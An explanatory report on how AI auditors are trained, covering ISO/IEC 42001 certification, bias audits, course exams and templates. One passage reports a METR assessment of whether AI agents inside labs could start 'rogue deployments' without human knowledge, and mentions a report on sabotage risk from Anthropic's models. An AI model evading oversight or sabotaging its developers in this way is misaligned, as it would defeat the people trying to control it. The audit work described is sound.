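# How AI auditors are trained when real audit findings are confidential

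## What AI auditors do and why most of their findings stay private

In an AI audit, someone who did not build the AI system systematically checks it, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own promises. Auditing is part of assurance, the broader work of giving other people justified confidence in an AI system. An audit mainly produces findings, which are recorded conclusions that something does or does not meet a criterion.

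AI auditing is a new occupation, and demand for it is rising. The international standards organisation, ISO (2025), published its rules for firms that certify AI management systems only in July 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading AI developers have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Audit laws in Illinois and California will add to the work. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition compares this work with that of financial accounting firms.

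People training to become AI auditors have few published reports to study, because most audit findings stay in the files of the auditor and the client. Air-accident investigators, by contrast, can study decades of published accident reports.

### Three kinds of audit

In a certification audit, a company asks an outside firm to confirm that it manages its AI as required by ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system here means the policies, processes and records that cover who approves a new model, how staff assess its risks and what they write down when something goes wrong. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might seek a certificate because its hospital customers want to see one. It pays a certification body, a firm that audits organisations and issues certificates, to send a team under a lead auditor, who plans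 the audit. In stage 1, the team studies the documents that describe the management system. In stage 2, it checks whether staff follow the company's policies. The company receives a written report for itself and a certificate to show customers. A smaller surveillance audit follows in each of the next two years, and a recertification audit in the third.

These steps come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 supplement for AI. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) is an accreditation body, which means it checks certification bodies. Its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, reproduces clauses from both standards, including the rules on findings and secrecy.

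A certification audit examines an organisation, and only indirectly its software. The rules list interviews, observation of processes and review of documents as ways to gather evidence. They permit other methods, but an auditor could use all the listed ones without running a single X-ray through the model. A well-organised management system could therefore include a program that misses tumours, at least for a while. The certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products.

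A bias audit of a hiring tool is narrower and more numerical. Suppose a retailer uses software to score job applicants and interviews those above a cut-off. The auditor obtains the scores and compares groups. If the software passes 80 of 400 men (20 per cent) and 42 of 300 women (14 per cent), the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, so the auditor would report this one. The retailer or the software vendor normally pays, and a consultancy or a team of academics does the analysis. Whoever commissioned the audit receives a statistical report, and in a few places, such as New York City, the employer must also publish a summary.

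Who counts as an auditor is less clear here than in certification. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents, selected from 4,259 on AI auditing because they dealt with how the parts of an AI system work together. Hiring was the application in 12 per cent of them, second only to healthcare. Fewer than half of the 58 used the word "auditor", and those that did mostly left out the person's position, qualifications and skills. About two thirds described the job as shared among several roles, including developers and end-users. The sample is a poor guide to how firms audit hiring in practice, since the documents were selected for another purpose and most propose a method without applying it. It does suggest that a course on bias auditing has no agreed job description to teach towards.

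The third kind of work is a safety audit of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. The example closest to a full audit comes from METR, a research organisation that tests such models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in what it calls a pilot assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works towards an answer), and supplied non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small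 rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

METR, by contrast, is funded by donations, though the developers give it free access to models and the tokens (units of usage) it uses for testing. The pilot produced a private report for each company and one public report on all four. METR says the process has no established template, so there was no standard like ISO/IEC 42001 to audit against. This work also lacks the settled system of accreditation that certification has. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House accord. The question is fair, though Desai has a commercial interest in it because Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance.

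### One finding, from discovery to publication

The X-ray company's procedure requires staff to write an impact assessment, a study of whom a system could harm, before each release. During stage 2, the auditor asks for the records of several releases and finds that one major update went out with no assessment.

The auditor now records a nonconformity, a finding that the company does not meet a requirement. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the auditor must tie the finding to a specific requirement and set out the evidence in detail, then discuss it with the client to check that the evidence is accurate and the client understands the finding. The auditor may not suggest a cause or a remedy. If the company argues that the update was too small to need an assessment, the lead auditor tries to settle the disagreement and records anything left unresolved. Before the closing meeting, the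 team grades the finding as minor or major.

The company's managers hear the result at that meeting and later receive it in the written report, which remains the property of the certification body. They work out why nobody wrote the assessment and propose a correction. Then someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. An acceptable plan is enough for a minor nonconformity, but the certification body must verify that the company has corrected a major one. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must conduct another stage 2 before recommending certification.

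Once the company is certified, outsiders cannot see the finding. The certificate gives the company's name and location, the dates, the standard, the scope, and the version of the statement of applicability (the company's list of the controls it applies). Anyone can ask the certification body whether the certificate is still valid, but neither the certificate nor that check reveals the missing assessment, or even the number of nonconformities. A company that needed a second stage 2 audit receives the same kind of certificate as one that passed cleanly.

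The finding stays in the certification body's files. The certification body must store them securely and keep them for the current certification cycle plus one more, which can mean about six years when cycles last three. Next year's surveillance auditor will look up the missing assessment and check what the company did about it. A competing certification body may see the finding too, but only if it takes over the client and wants to rely on the earlier audits. It must then obtain evidence such as reports and records of corrective action.

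Some findings from METR's pilot did become public, though the companies could withhold information at several points. METR first wrote private reports. The companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, sending them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. None of them could veto the report, whereas under some earlier arrangements METR had to submit evaluation reports for approval.

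METR is unusually open about what its report leaves out. Any company could have quietly left the pilot at any point before approving the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without any note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR attributes part of this to its need for good working relationships with the companies it assesses.

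METR stands by its conclusions and states that, apart from the exceptions it marks, no redacted information was important to them. That may satisfy a policymaker, but a trainee loses more. The redactions left the conclusions largely intact but removed some of the supporting detail, and trainees learn to audit from details such as what the assessor asked for, what looked odd, and which explanation turned out to be wrong.

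### Rules, contracts and the reasons for them

Certification bodies keep client information confidential by default. Clause 8.4.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client in advance what they intend to make public, and everything else is confidential unless the client has published it. They don't have to give a reason for keeping a finding private, and they generally need the client's written consent to show one to a third party. Neighbouring clauses also cover what they hear about a client from complainants and regulators, and bind committee members and contractors as well as employees. If a law or a contract (with the accreditation body, for instance) requires or allows disclosure to someone else, the certification body must notify the client unless the law forbids notification.

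ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ask the client before the audit whether it will withhold anything relevant because it is confidential or sensitive, such as source code, raw data, or records on the design and effectiveness of controls. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without the material. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the two sides agree on access. They must also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information. This requirement is a sensible protection, but it leaves the decision about adequacy to a firm whose fee depends on the audit going ahead. It also means that some faults never become findings, because no auditor sees the evidence.

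Individual auditors also have their own duty of confidentiality. PECB, a company that trains and certifies people in many fields, publishes a code of ethics in its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*. The code's sixth item requires auditors to preserve the confidentiality of information belonging to "any present or former employer or client", so the duty continues after the job ends. The code also covers PECB's trainers and examiners. An experienced auditor who teaches for PECB therefore knows years of real cases but has promised not to disclose them. A well-disguised anecdote might be acceptable, but the trainer has to judge whether the disguise is good enough and bears the risk of being wrong.

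Audit findings at frontier developers stay private mostly because of private contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of frontier audits, notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

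In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. These statements are hard to reconcile with the reported negotiating position, although the sources were anonymous and the talks were still under way.

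The companies said they were worried about trade secrets. In embedded evaluation, outside staff work within the company, and the companies feared that these people could take proprietary knowledge to a rival. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the labs adopt the second measure, it will also affect training, because auditors gain much of their experience by comparing one client with the next.

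Security is the other main reason findings stay private. Until a flaw in a safeguard is fixed, a report describing it can help people get past the safeguard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 even lets clients ask, in exceptional cases, for limits on the disclosure of information as basic as their certification status. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

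The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. One partial remedy is to let an outsider read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, along with further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic again shared an unredacted text for the equivalent report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. These reviews give the public some reason to trust the redactions, but a student still has only the redacted version to learn from.

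### Why lecturers keep to generic material

Secrecy may be only part of the reason auditing courses use invented companies. ISO/IEC 42006 has a separate rule that would keep real clients out of many classrooms even if the clients had no objection. Clause 5.2.2.2 allows a certification body to arrange public courses on AI management systems or on auditing, and allows its staff to lecture on them, provided that they give "only generic and publicly available information". The clause is in the section on impartiality, among examples of activities that create no conflict of interest, three chapters before the rules on confidentiality.

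This restriction is meant to prevent consultancy. A certification body may not advise a client on its AI management system and then certify that system, because it would be assessing its own work. For the same reason, it may not carry out the client's internal audits or recommend specific solutions. A public course could become a way of giving such advice. The X-ray company, six months from its audit, might send two employees to a course where they learn exactly which risk assessment the lecturer's colleagues had approved at another firm. That cannot happen if the lecturer sticks to generic material. The permission does not cover in-house courses or courses for a particular client.

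Information has to meet both of the clause's conditions. If a client published its entire audit report, the confidentiality rule would no longer apply to its contents. But a close study of one company's failures would still sound specific, and a cautious certification body might leave it out of the lecture. The clause doesn't define "generic", so much depends on how strictly accreditation assessors read the word.

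This rule does not apply to universities and training companies that do not certify organisations. When they use invented cases, the reason must be confidentiality or convenience, because a course author can give an invented company exactly the faults the lesson needs. Lifting confidentiality would therefore remove only one of the reasons for teaching with invented cases.

### Outside the firm and inside it

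Trainees can usually see the confidential findings of the firm they work for, even though the public and competing firms cannot. Everyone who acts for a certification body must keep what they learn confidential, and a trainee can accept that duty too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 explicitly allows auditors-in-training to take part in audits if the certification body appoints a competent auditor as evaluator, who takes final responsibility for the trainee's findings. Under the standard, the certification body can also require clients to accommodate observers, including trainee auditors.

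A junior on the X-ray audit could therefore read the release records, notice the gap, and listen while the team argued over whether it was minor or major. To join the team, though, the junior needs a certification body to offer a place and an evaluator. The client must also agree to observers beforehand, and it can object to a named member of the team. Someone who has paid for a course but has no employer in the field still can't see audit findings.

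Trainees are less certain to have access to the firm's old files. ISO/IEC 17021-1 neither requires nor forbids a firm to open its archive to them, so the firm can decide, within its confidentiality arrangements with each client. If those arrangements allow it, a certification body could build a very good in-house course from six years of its own nonconformities.

Frontier work is the main exception to insiders' easy access. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and only the researchers directly involved see the most sensitive facts. This is meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems, and to limit the damage a disloyal colleague could do. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that future audits show certain material only to part of the team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure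 agreement. A new researcher at such an organisation may therefore never learn of an important finding made by close colleagues.

In certification, accreditation assessors probably see the most, because they check the certification bodies. They can attend real audits as observers, and the contract between the certification body and the accreditation body can give them access to confidential files. Because they visit several certification bodies, they are also among the few people who could compare how different firms treat the same fault. The table shows what each person can see in a certification audit under the clauses that NABCB reproduces.

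| | Outsider | Course student | Junior on the audit team | Accreditation assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate: name, scope, dates, validity | Yes, on request, with rare exceptions for security | Same as an outsider | Yes | Yes |
| Nonconformities and the audit report | Only if the client publishes them or consents | Same as an outsider; the course supplies invented ones | Yes, for this audit | Yes, in the files the contract opens |
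| Evidence behind a finding | No | Invented evidence only | Yes, for the tasks the lead auditor assigns, minus what the client withholds | Yes, when witnessing an audit or reviewing its file |
| Debate over whether a finding is minor or major | No | Classroom discussion of invented cases | Yes | When witnessing an audit |
| Findings about the firm's other clients | No | No | Depends on the firm's access rules | Yes, in the files the contract opens |
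| Findings made by competing certification bodies | No | No | Rarely, when a client changes supplier | Yes, at the other bodies the assessor checks |

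## What courses, exams and templates teach

Newcomers without a job in the field can pay to take a lead-auditor course, which lasts about a week and covers how to plan, carry out and report an audit of a management system. "Lead auditor" is also the name of a job and a personal credential, but completing the course alone earns neither.

PECB, the company whose code of ethics binds its trainers to secrecy, runs one such course for ISO/IEC 42001. The course is a good main example because PECB publishes its exam structure, its credential rules and a sample case with questions.

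### Five days in the classroom

Suppose a hospital compliance officer who has never taken part in an audit signs up in the UK for the *Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* course, which the training company QA resells. QA lists the course at "Fundamentals" level, with prices from £3,010 plus VAT, including the exam. Students should already have a basic understanding of AI and the standard.

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* describes a five-day course. The first day covers what an AI management system is and what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The second covers audit principles and how to prepare an audit, the third covers work at the client's site, and the fourth covers closing the audit. Students take the exam on the fifth day. They also receive more than 450 pages of explanations, examples and exercises. Judging by the competencies PECB lists for the exam, students should finish the course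 able to decide whether an audit is feasible, run an opening meeting, choose a sample of records, write a test plan and draft a report.

Trainers lecture, illustrate their points with case studies, and set quizzes and essay-type exercises. The course description doesn't mention role play, although interviews are one of the main ways auditors gather evidence. Other providers put more stress on practice. The certification firm LRQA promises "realistic exercises" and work on writing up nonconformities in its five-day, 40-hour course, *ISO 42001 Auditor/Lead Auditor*. But LRQA designed the course for people who already audit, and sends them preparatory work. BSI, the UK's national standards body and a certification body, charges £2,585 plus VAT for its four-day *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Lead Auditor Training Course*.

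None of these three course descriptions mentions students working through a real client's audit file, even an anonymised one. Tutors may still discuss real events in class. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification* (2024) describes tutors with years of hands-on experience who use "relevant and contemporary examples". But BSI and LRQA also certify organisations, so on public courses their tutors must follow the rule that limits lecturers to generic and public information.

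The essay exercises are probably the part of PECB's course closest to an auditor's daily work. To write up a nonconformity, the student must choose the requirement, select the evidence and connect the two in a few sentences that a client could challenge. The exam contains no such task. PECB still uses essay exams in some programmes but is gradually replacing them with multiple-choice ones. Candidates who take a multiple-choice exam online get their results at once, rather than in the three to eight weeks an essay exam takes, but examiners no longer see whether they can write a finding.

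### What the exam covers

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* gives candidates three hours to answer 80 questions, each with three options and one correct answer. Candidates may consult a paper copy of the standard, the course materials, their own notes and a dictionary. This is reasonable, because a working auditor also has the standard to hand. The pass mark is 70 per cent, or 56 correct answers.

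The questions fall into seven subject areas. Twelve cover the principles of AI management systems, including basic ideas such as machine learning and neural networks, and eight cover the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The remaining 60 are about auditing: 16 on its general principles, 9 on preparing an audit, 19 on conducting one, 7 on closing it and 9 on managing a programme of audits.

The exam mostly tests audit procedure, and only 20 of its 80 questions cover AI management systems and the standard. PECB sets a pass mark for the whole exam and lists none for the separate areas, so a candidate could in principle miss all 20, answer the other 60 correctly and pass with 75 per cent. This is an extreme case, since it is hard to answer questions about conducting an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without knowing what the standard requires.

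Outsiders can't inspect the exam questions because candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not discuss the content with anyone. The public evidence is the specification and the sample in PECB's candidate handbook.

### The Company A case

In the sample, Company A, which specialises in unspecified "AI solutions", undergoes its stage 1 audit. A team led by an auditor called John reads the company's scope, objectives and policies, then its risk management documents, then its procedures, and finally its worksheets and forms. The AI policy and the procedures are inconsistent in format, and some documents have no version number or approval date.

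The team then checks site conditions, including security rules and the use of personal protective equipment, which would be more relevant in a factory. It does not thoroughly assess the company's technological infrastructure. At the end, the auditors tell Company A their conclusions orally and point out concerns that could become nonconformities in stage 2.

Five questions follow. The handbook prints no answer key, so the answers in the table are the likely ones.

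| What the candidate must decide | Likely answer | What the question tests |
|---|---|---|
| Was the location right? | Yes, the company's own premises | Where stage 1 takes place |
| How would auditors grade the missing document details if they were still missing in stage 2? | Minor nonconformity | Grading of findings |
| Did the team communicate its conclusions correctly? | No, it should have put them in writing | Rules on reporting |
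| Can the team now prepare its audit tools and test plans? | No, it did not fully assess the infrastructure | Planning of stage 2 |
| Did the team choose the documents in a sensible way? | Yes, it began with strategy and moved to detail | Document review |

Four of the five questions are about how the audit team behaved. The other, on grading, is about a fault in Company A's paperwork. None is about how an AI system behaves, so the answers would be the same whether Company A sold chatbots or tumour detectors.

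Missing version numbers matter. If the X-ray company from the previous section had two undated versions of its procedure, one requiring an impact assessment for every release and the other only for major releases, the auditor who found a release without an assessment could not tell whether anyone had broken the rule. Stage 1 is also mainly a document review, so a case set there will naturally be about documents.

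A more serious limitation is that the candidate never has to find a flaw. In a real audit, someone has to notice that the ninth document in a pile of forty has no approval date. PECB's scenario states the flaw outright, and the candidate only has to grade it. The question on test plans is easier still, because the likely answer repeats the scenario's sentence about infrastructure almost word for word. In the last question, both wrong options misstate the order in which the team read the documents, so a careful reader could reject them without knowing anything about auditing. The questions on grading and on written conclusions do require some knowledge of the rules.

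Five questions are a small sample, and PECB may have chosen easy ones for its handbook. The full exam may test more technical skills, since the competencies include "technical verification" as a way of collecting evidence. A multiple-choice question could state that the X-ray software finds 94 of 100 tumours at one hospital and 71 of 100 at another, then ask which records or tests the auditor should request next. But it would not test whether the candidate can find such a discrepancy, which is the hard part of the job.

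### How much a candidate needs to know to pass

With three options per question, a blind guess succeeds one time in three. A candidate who knows the answers to 44 questions and guesses the other 36 can expect 12 lucky hits, for a total of 56, exactly the pass mark. More generally, someone who knows *k* answers can expect a score of

*k* + (80 − *k*) / 3,

which reaches 56 when *k* is 44. So the 70 per cent pass mark corresponds, for a candidate who guesses, to knowing 55 per cent of the answers.

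A candidate with an expected score of 56 needs at least 12 correct guesses out of 36 to pass, and the chance of that, from the binomial distribution, is about 56 per cent. Students who took the course through a PECB partner get one free retake. If this candidate learned nothing in between and the second paper was equally hard, the chance of passing at least one of the two would be about 81 per cent. PECB doesn't limit further attempts, but candidates have to pay for them. A candidate who knows only 40 answers has about a 23 per cent chance of passing at each attempt.

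Blind guessing is rare in practice, because most people can rule out an option that looks silly. Someone who knows 32 answers and can eliminate one wrong option in each of the other 48 questions will guess about 24 of those correctly, again scoring about 56. That candidate knows only 40 per cent of the material outright, although ruling out wrong options also takes some knowledge.

The exam is open-book, so few candidates will need to guess 36 times with the standard and their course notes on the desk, and a typical successful candidate probably had good grounds for more than 44 answers. But some of those answers will come from looking up a rule under light time pressure. To ensure that a candidate at the threshold knew 70 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, PECB would have to set the pass mark at 64 correct answers, or 80 per cent.

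### ISACA's credential for people who already audit

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and manage information technology, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025. The closed-book exam lasts two and a half hours and has 90 multiple-choice questions with four options each. ISACA tells candidates to answer every question because there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

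ISACA converts the number of correct answers on its exam to a scale from 200 to 800 and sets the pass mark at 450. Its candidate guide doesn't state how many correct answers a 450 requires, and some of the 90 questions are trial items that don't count, so the arithmetic used for PECB's exam can't be applied here. Candidates can make up to four attempts in twelve months. They must wait 30 days before the second attempt and 90 days before each later one, and they pay the full fee each time.

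ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists three parts: AI governance and risk (33 per cent of the exam), AI operations (46 per cent), and auditing tools and techniques (21 per cent). The operations part includes data management, change control, supervision of a system's outputs, testing techniques, threats specific to AI and incident response. These topics are much closer to the technology than most of PECB's syllabus. ISACA can give them more weight because it assumes that its candidates already know how to audit.

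To qualify, a person needs either ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor credential or an accounting or internal-audit qualification from ISACA's list, plus a role in IT audit or advice for the second route. In July 2025, after the launch, ISACA added six credentials to the list from bodies in Canada, Australia, Japan and elsewhere. The list in *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* now includes accounting qualifications from England and Wales, Nigeria and Hong Kong.

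These qualifications are evidence of a background in auditing or accounting, but not in AI. An ISACA brochure from May 2025 listed "some technical experience with AI systems" among the standards for the credential. That experience is not among the application steps in ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, which are an active qualifying credential, the exam, a fee and an application, followed by ten hours a year of further training in AI. An IT adviser with an accounting qualification could complete them all without having audited an AI system. For preparation, ISACA offers a database of more than 200 practice questions and a workshop of two eight-hour days.

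In its brochure for the credential, ISACA says that everyone who passes the exam and becomes certified has the "ability to audit AI-driven systems", including large language models. In the candidate guide, it says only that the pass mark represents "the minimum standard of knowledge". A multiple-choice exam can support the guide's claim, but the brochure's claim would need evidence from audits that certified people had carried out, and ISACA cites none there.

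### Projects, free courses and unpublished pass rates

BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms and trains auditors, devotes more of its training to testing. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) lists five courses, one of them entirely on bias, accuracy and the statistics of AI testing. The programme would prepare students more directly than Company A's for auditing hiring software, where the central task is to compare selection rates and judge whether a gap could be due to chance. Students who want the professional certification must also pass an exam and complete a capstone, an extended final project in which they produce their own work, as they would in an essay exam.

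Anyone can take free training and an exam from ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria for AI, as it explained at the launch of its Canadian branch. All its certified auditors take a foundation course, and further exams cover particular rules such as the EU's data-protection regulation and New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools. The engineering association IEEE verifies applicants' work experience before they take the course and exam for its CertifAIEd certificate.

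AIQI Consortium's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* teaches the rules for certification bodies. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, hosts the course, which is free, online and self-paced and includes case studies. Its intended students include lead auditors, accreditation assessors, companies seeking a certificate, and the people who review reports and decide on certificates. It would help a newcomer understand how much time an audit needs and what competence the team should have, but its stated aims do not include detecting faults.

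PECB's course page and ISACA's credential page give no pass rates, and ISACA's page does not say how many people hold the credential. BABL AI's first students graduated in October 2023 (Werner, 2023, *BABL AI Celebrates First Graduates from AI Auditing Certification Program*). A note BABL AI added in January 2026 mentions growing enrolment but gives no figure. Without pass rates, an employer can't tell whether an exam fails half its candidates or almost none. Even a low pass rate would only show that an exam was hard. To learn whether passing makes someone better at finding faults, a researcher would have to compare exam scores with results on audits where the faults were already known.

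### Templates

Students may also leave a course with templates to use on their first audits. LRQA's course includes auditing templates, and ISACA has published an AI audit toolkit. An audit template is usually a checklist with one requirement per row and spaces for the evidence and conclusion, or a report with headings and some standard wording already in place.

Two auditors in different cities who use a form with the row "Impact assessment completed before release?" will ask for the same records, which makes their results easier to compare. The lead auditor can see from an empty space that someone has skipped a check, and the following year's team knows where to look for the earlier answer. Beginners can also learn from the form which questions more experienced people thought worth asking. The Indian accreditation body NABCB has a similar checklist for assessing certification bodies, which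 goes through the rules for those bodies clause by clause.

But auditors also learn from the row when to stop checking. Suppose the X-ray company shows the auditor an assessment for each of three releases, and the auditor enters the three dates and marks the requirement as met. All three assessments contain the same paragraph about adult patients, even though the third release extended the software to children. The form has no row for whether an assessment fits the release it describes. An auditor with twenty years' experience might read the documents and feel uneasy, but a beginner who learned the work from the form has less reason to read past the date.

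Checklist designers can add a row for each fault that someone has missed, and this works up to a point. But an audit has a fixed number of days, so each extra row leaves less time to follow up something odd. Rows also come from known faults, so a checklist is weakest where a technology is changing quickly.

Standard wording in a report creates another risk. If the template contains a sentence such as "The organisation maintains effective controls over changes to its AI systems", the auditor has to delete it when the controls are poor. An auditor who is short of time, or who didn't review the change records, may leave it in. The client then receives a confident conclusion and can't tell that no work supports it. Copying last year's report has the same effect, with the added problem that the old text may once have been true.

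Identical paragraphs in reports on very different companies would be a strong sign of copying, but the reports are confidential, so almost no one except accreditation assessors can compare them. This also makes it hard to estimate how often AI auditors copy their conclusions. LRQA's course page has no comparison of audits done with and without its templates, so the benefits and harms described here rest on reasoning about how people use forms.

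Better forms can reduce the risk of copying. A template can leave the conclusion blank and require the auditor to name the record examined, its date and the person interviewed, since these details are rarely correct when pasted into another client's file. This also fits the existing rules on recording nonconformities. A course could also have students complete a form for a case in which no row covers the important fault.

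### What providers say an exam is for

Training providers have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism, which is that they assess knowledge separately from experience. The exam shows that a person knows the vocabulary, the standard and the order of events in an audit, and someone else then checks whether the person has audit experience. PECB derived its list of competencies from a job analysis and a survey, and accreditation bodies in the United States, the UK and Korea have accredited it to certify people. It states that its certifications are not licences.

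The same exam leads to four PECB credentials, depending on experience. All of them also require the holder to sign the code of ethics.

| PECB credential for ISO/IEC 42001 | Professional experience | Of which in AI | Hours of audit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional Auditor | None | None | None |
| Auditor | 2 years | 1 year | 200 |
| Lead Auditor | 5 years | 2 years | 300 |
| Senior Lead Auditor | 10 years | 7 years | 1,000 |

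A compliance officer who passes the exam on the fifth day becomes only a Provisional Auditor. To move up, the officer must submit a CV and two references from people who have worked with the officer and are neither relatives nor subordinates. PECB also checks a log of audit hours, which can come from internal audits, supplier audits or certification audits. A Lead Auditor needs 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. In its current table of requirements, PECB specifies experience of auditing management systems but does not say that the systems must concern AI.

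The division between knowledge and experience works well for the senior credentials, but the experience check mainly counts hours. A log of 300 hours shows that someone took part in audits for that long. It can't show which faults the person overlooked, because nobody recorded those. Renewal is even less strict, since a Lead Auditor needs 90 hours of professional development over three years and PECB accepts private study and conferences as well as audits.

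BSI looks more closely at performance. Its first qualification for AI auditors takes seven days, combines several courses with exams and has no formal prerequisites. "Practical application" comes at the third and last step. People who want BSI to certify them submit a list of example audits, and BSI asks a line manager or audit client who observed or took part in one for feedback. An observer can judge whether an auditor prepares well, listens and follows up vague answers, which a multiple-choice exam can't test. But a manager who sat in on the audit may have missed the same fault as the auditor, and a client who knew about a fault may be happy that the auditor didn't find it.

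Separating the exam from audit experience also depends on employers understanding which of the two a job applicant has completed. Certification bodies can't rely on the exam alone, because ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for their auditors' experience. A company hiring its first internal AI auditor, or a consultancy that audits hiring software, can set its own requirements. It may see "passed the Lead Auditor exam" on a CV and not realise that the applicant has never been on an audit.

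## Supervised audits and the shortage of experienced supervisors

Suppose the compliance officer who passed PECB's exam applies to a certification body for a job auditing AI management systems. Clause 7.2.2 of ISO/IEC 42006, which NABCB reproduces in its checklist, lists what the officer must have before working as a full auditor. The five-day course probably meets only the training requirement.

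### Before the first AI audit

The officer needs a university education or equivalent professional training, at least four years of full-time work in data protection or IT, and at least one year of work "related to AI systems". The clause leaves open whether the AI year can be one of the four. It also has no definition of "related to", so the certification body has to decide whether a year spent buying AI software for a hospital counts as much as a year spent building it. Work on patient privacy would probably count toward the four years, but work on fire safety and billing would not.

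ISO set these numbers shortly after dropping a similar one from ISO/IEC 27006-1, its standard for firms that certify information security. The previous version also required four years of work, but the 2024 version requires only experience "sufficient to act as auditor". In reply to a reader who asked whether six months or a year might now be enough, European Accreditation's *Question 49.1 ISO/IEC 27006-1 vs ISO/IEC 27006* (2025) states that there is no set limit and that the certification body decides. A fixed minimum is cruder, but it seems the better choice for AI at present, because certification bodies have little history from which to judge what is sufficient, and a firm short of auditors has a commercial reason to accept less experience.

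The officer must also complete at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit. Before acting as an AI auditor, the officer must gain experience of real audits, with a minimum of ten audit days or three management-system audits, including both stages, within the past five years. The officer can be an auditor-in-training for these. A more experienced auditor must supervise and evaluate the officer in at least one initial certification or recertification audit and at least one surveillance audit. The work must include reviewing documents and risk assessments, checking what the client has put into practice, and reporting. The wording leaves some doubt about whether all ten days need a supervisor or only those two audits.

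Ten days is about 80 hours, well below the 200 hours that PECB requires for its Auditor credential and far shorter than an accountant's training contract, which runs for years.

None of that experience has to involve AI. The clause gives audits against ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) as suitable examples. An officer could therefore spend the ten days checking how a paper mill handles customer complaints. That would be useful practice in choosing a sample of records, questioning a defensive manager and writing up a nonconformity, but not in judging whether the X-ray company tested its software on patients like those it will be used on.

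ISO/IEC 42006 deals with this gap partly by spreading competence across the team. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but only the team as a whole needs expertise in the technical aspects of the client's work. The team can also bring in a technical expert, who advises under an auditor's direction and may not act as an auditor. The auditors must collectively be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the responsible part of the management system. For example, if hospitals had complained that the software missed tumours in children, the team should be able to connect the complaints to the impact assessment that discussed only adults. This clause comes closest to requiring skill at catching real failures, but the standard sets no minimum amount of practice in it.

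### Who may lead a team

To lead a team, an auditor must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, from scoping and planning to the formal report. They must have done this under an experienced AI management-system auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

The first auditors could not have met this rule, because ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023 and no supervisor had yet conducted three audits against it. ISO therefore allows participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits to count instead, for up to two years after the year of publication. Since ISO published the standard containing this rule in 2025, the exception probably runs to the end of 2027.

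The exception is also loosely drafted. The main rule mentions three ISO/IEC 42001 audits only as the supervisor's experience, so the exception seems to relax the requirement for supervisors. But it uses the word "participation", which the clause uses for the candidate. On either reading, a candidate could qualify by the end of 2027 without any AI audits, under a supervisor whose record also consists of security audits. The clause doesn't require either of them to make up the missing AI audits later.

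Information security is a sensible field to borrow audit leaders from, because its auditors already examine access rights, change records and suppliers, all of which matter for AI. They have less reason to know how a model can perform well on average and badly for one group of patients. Once these leaders have conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, they can supervise others under the permanent rule, and will teach them whatever they have worked out for themselves.

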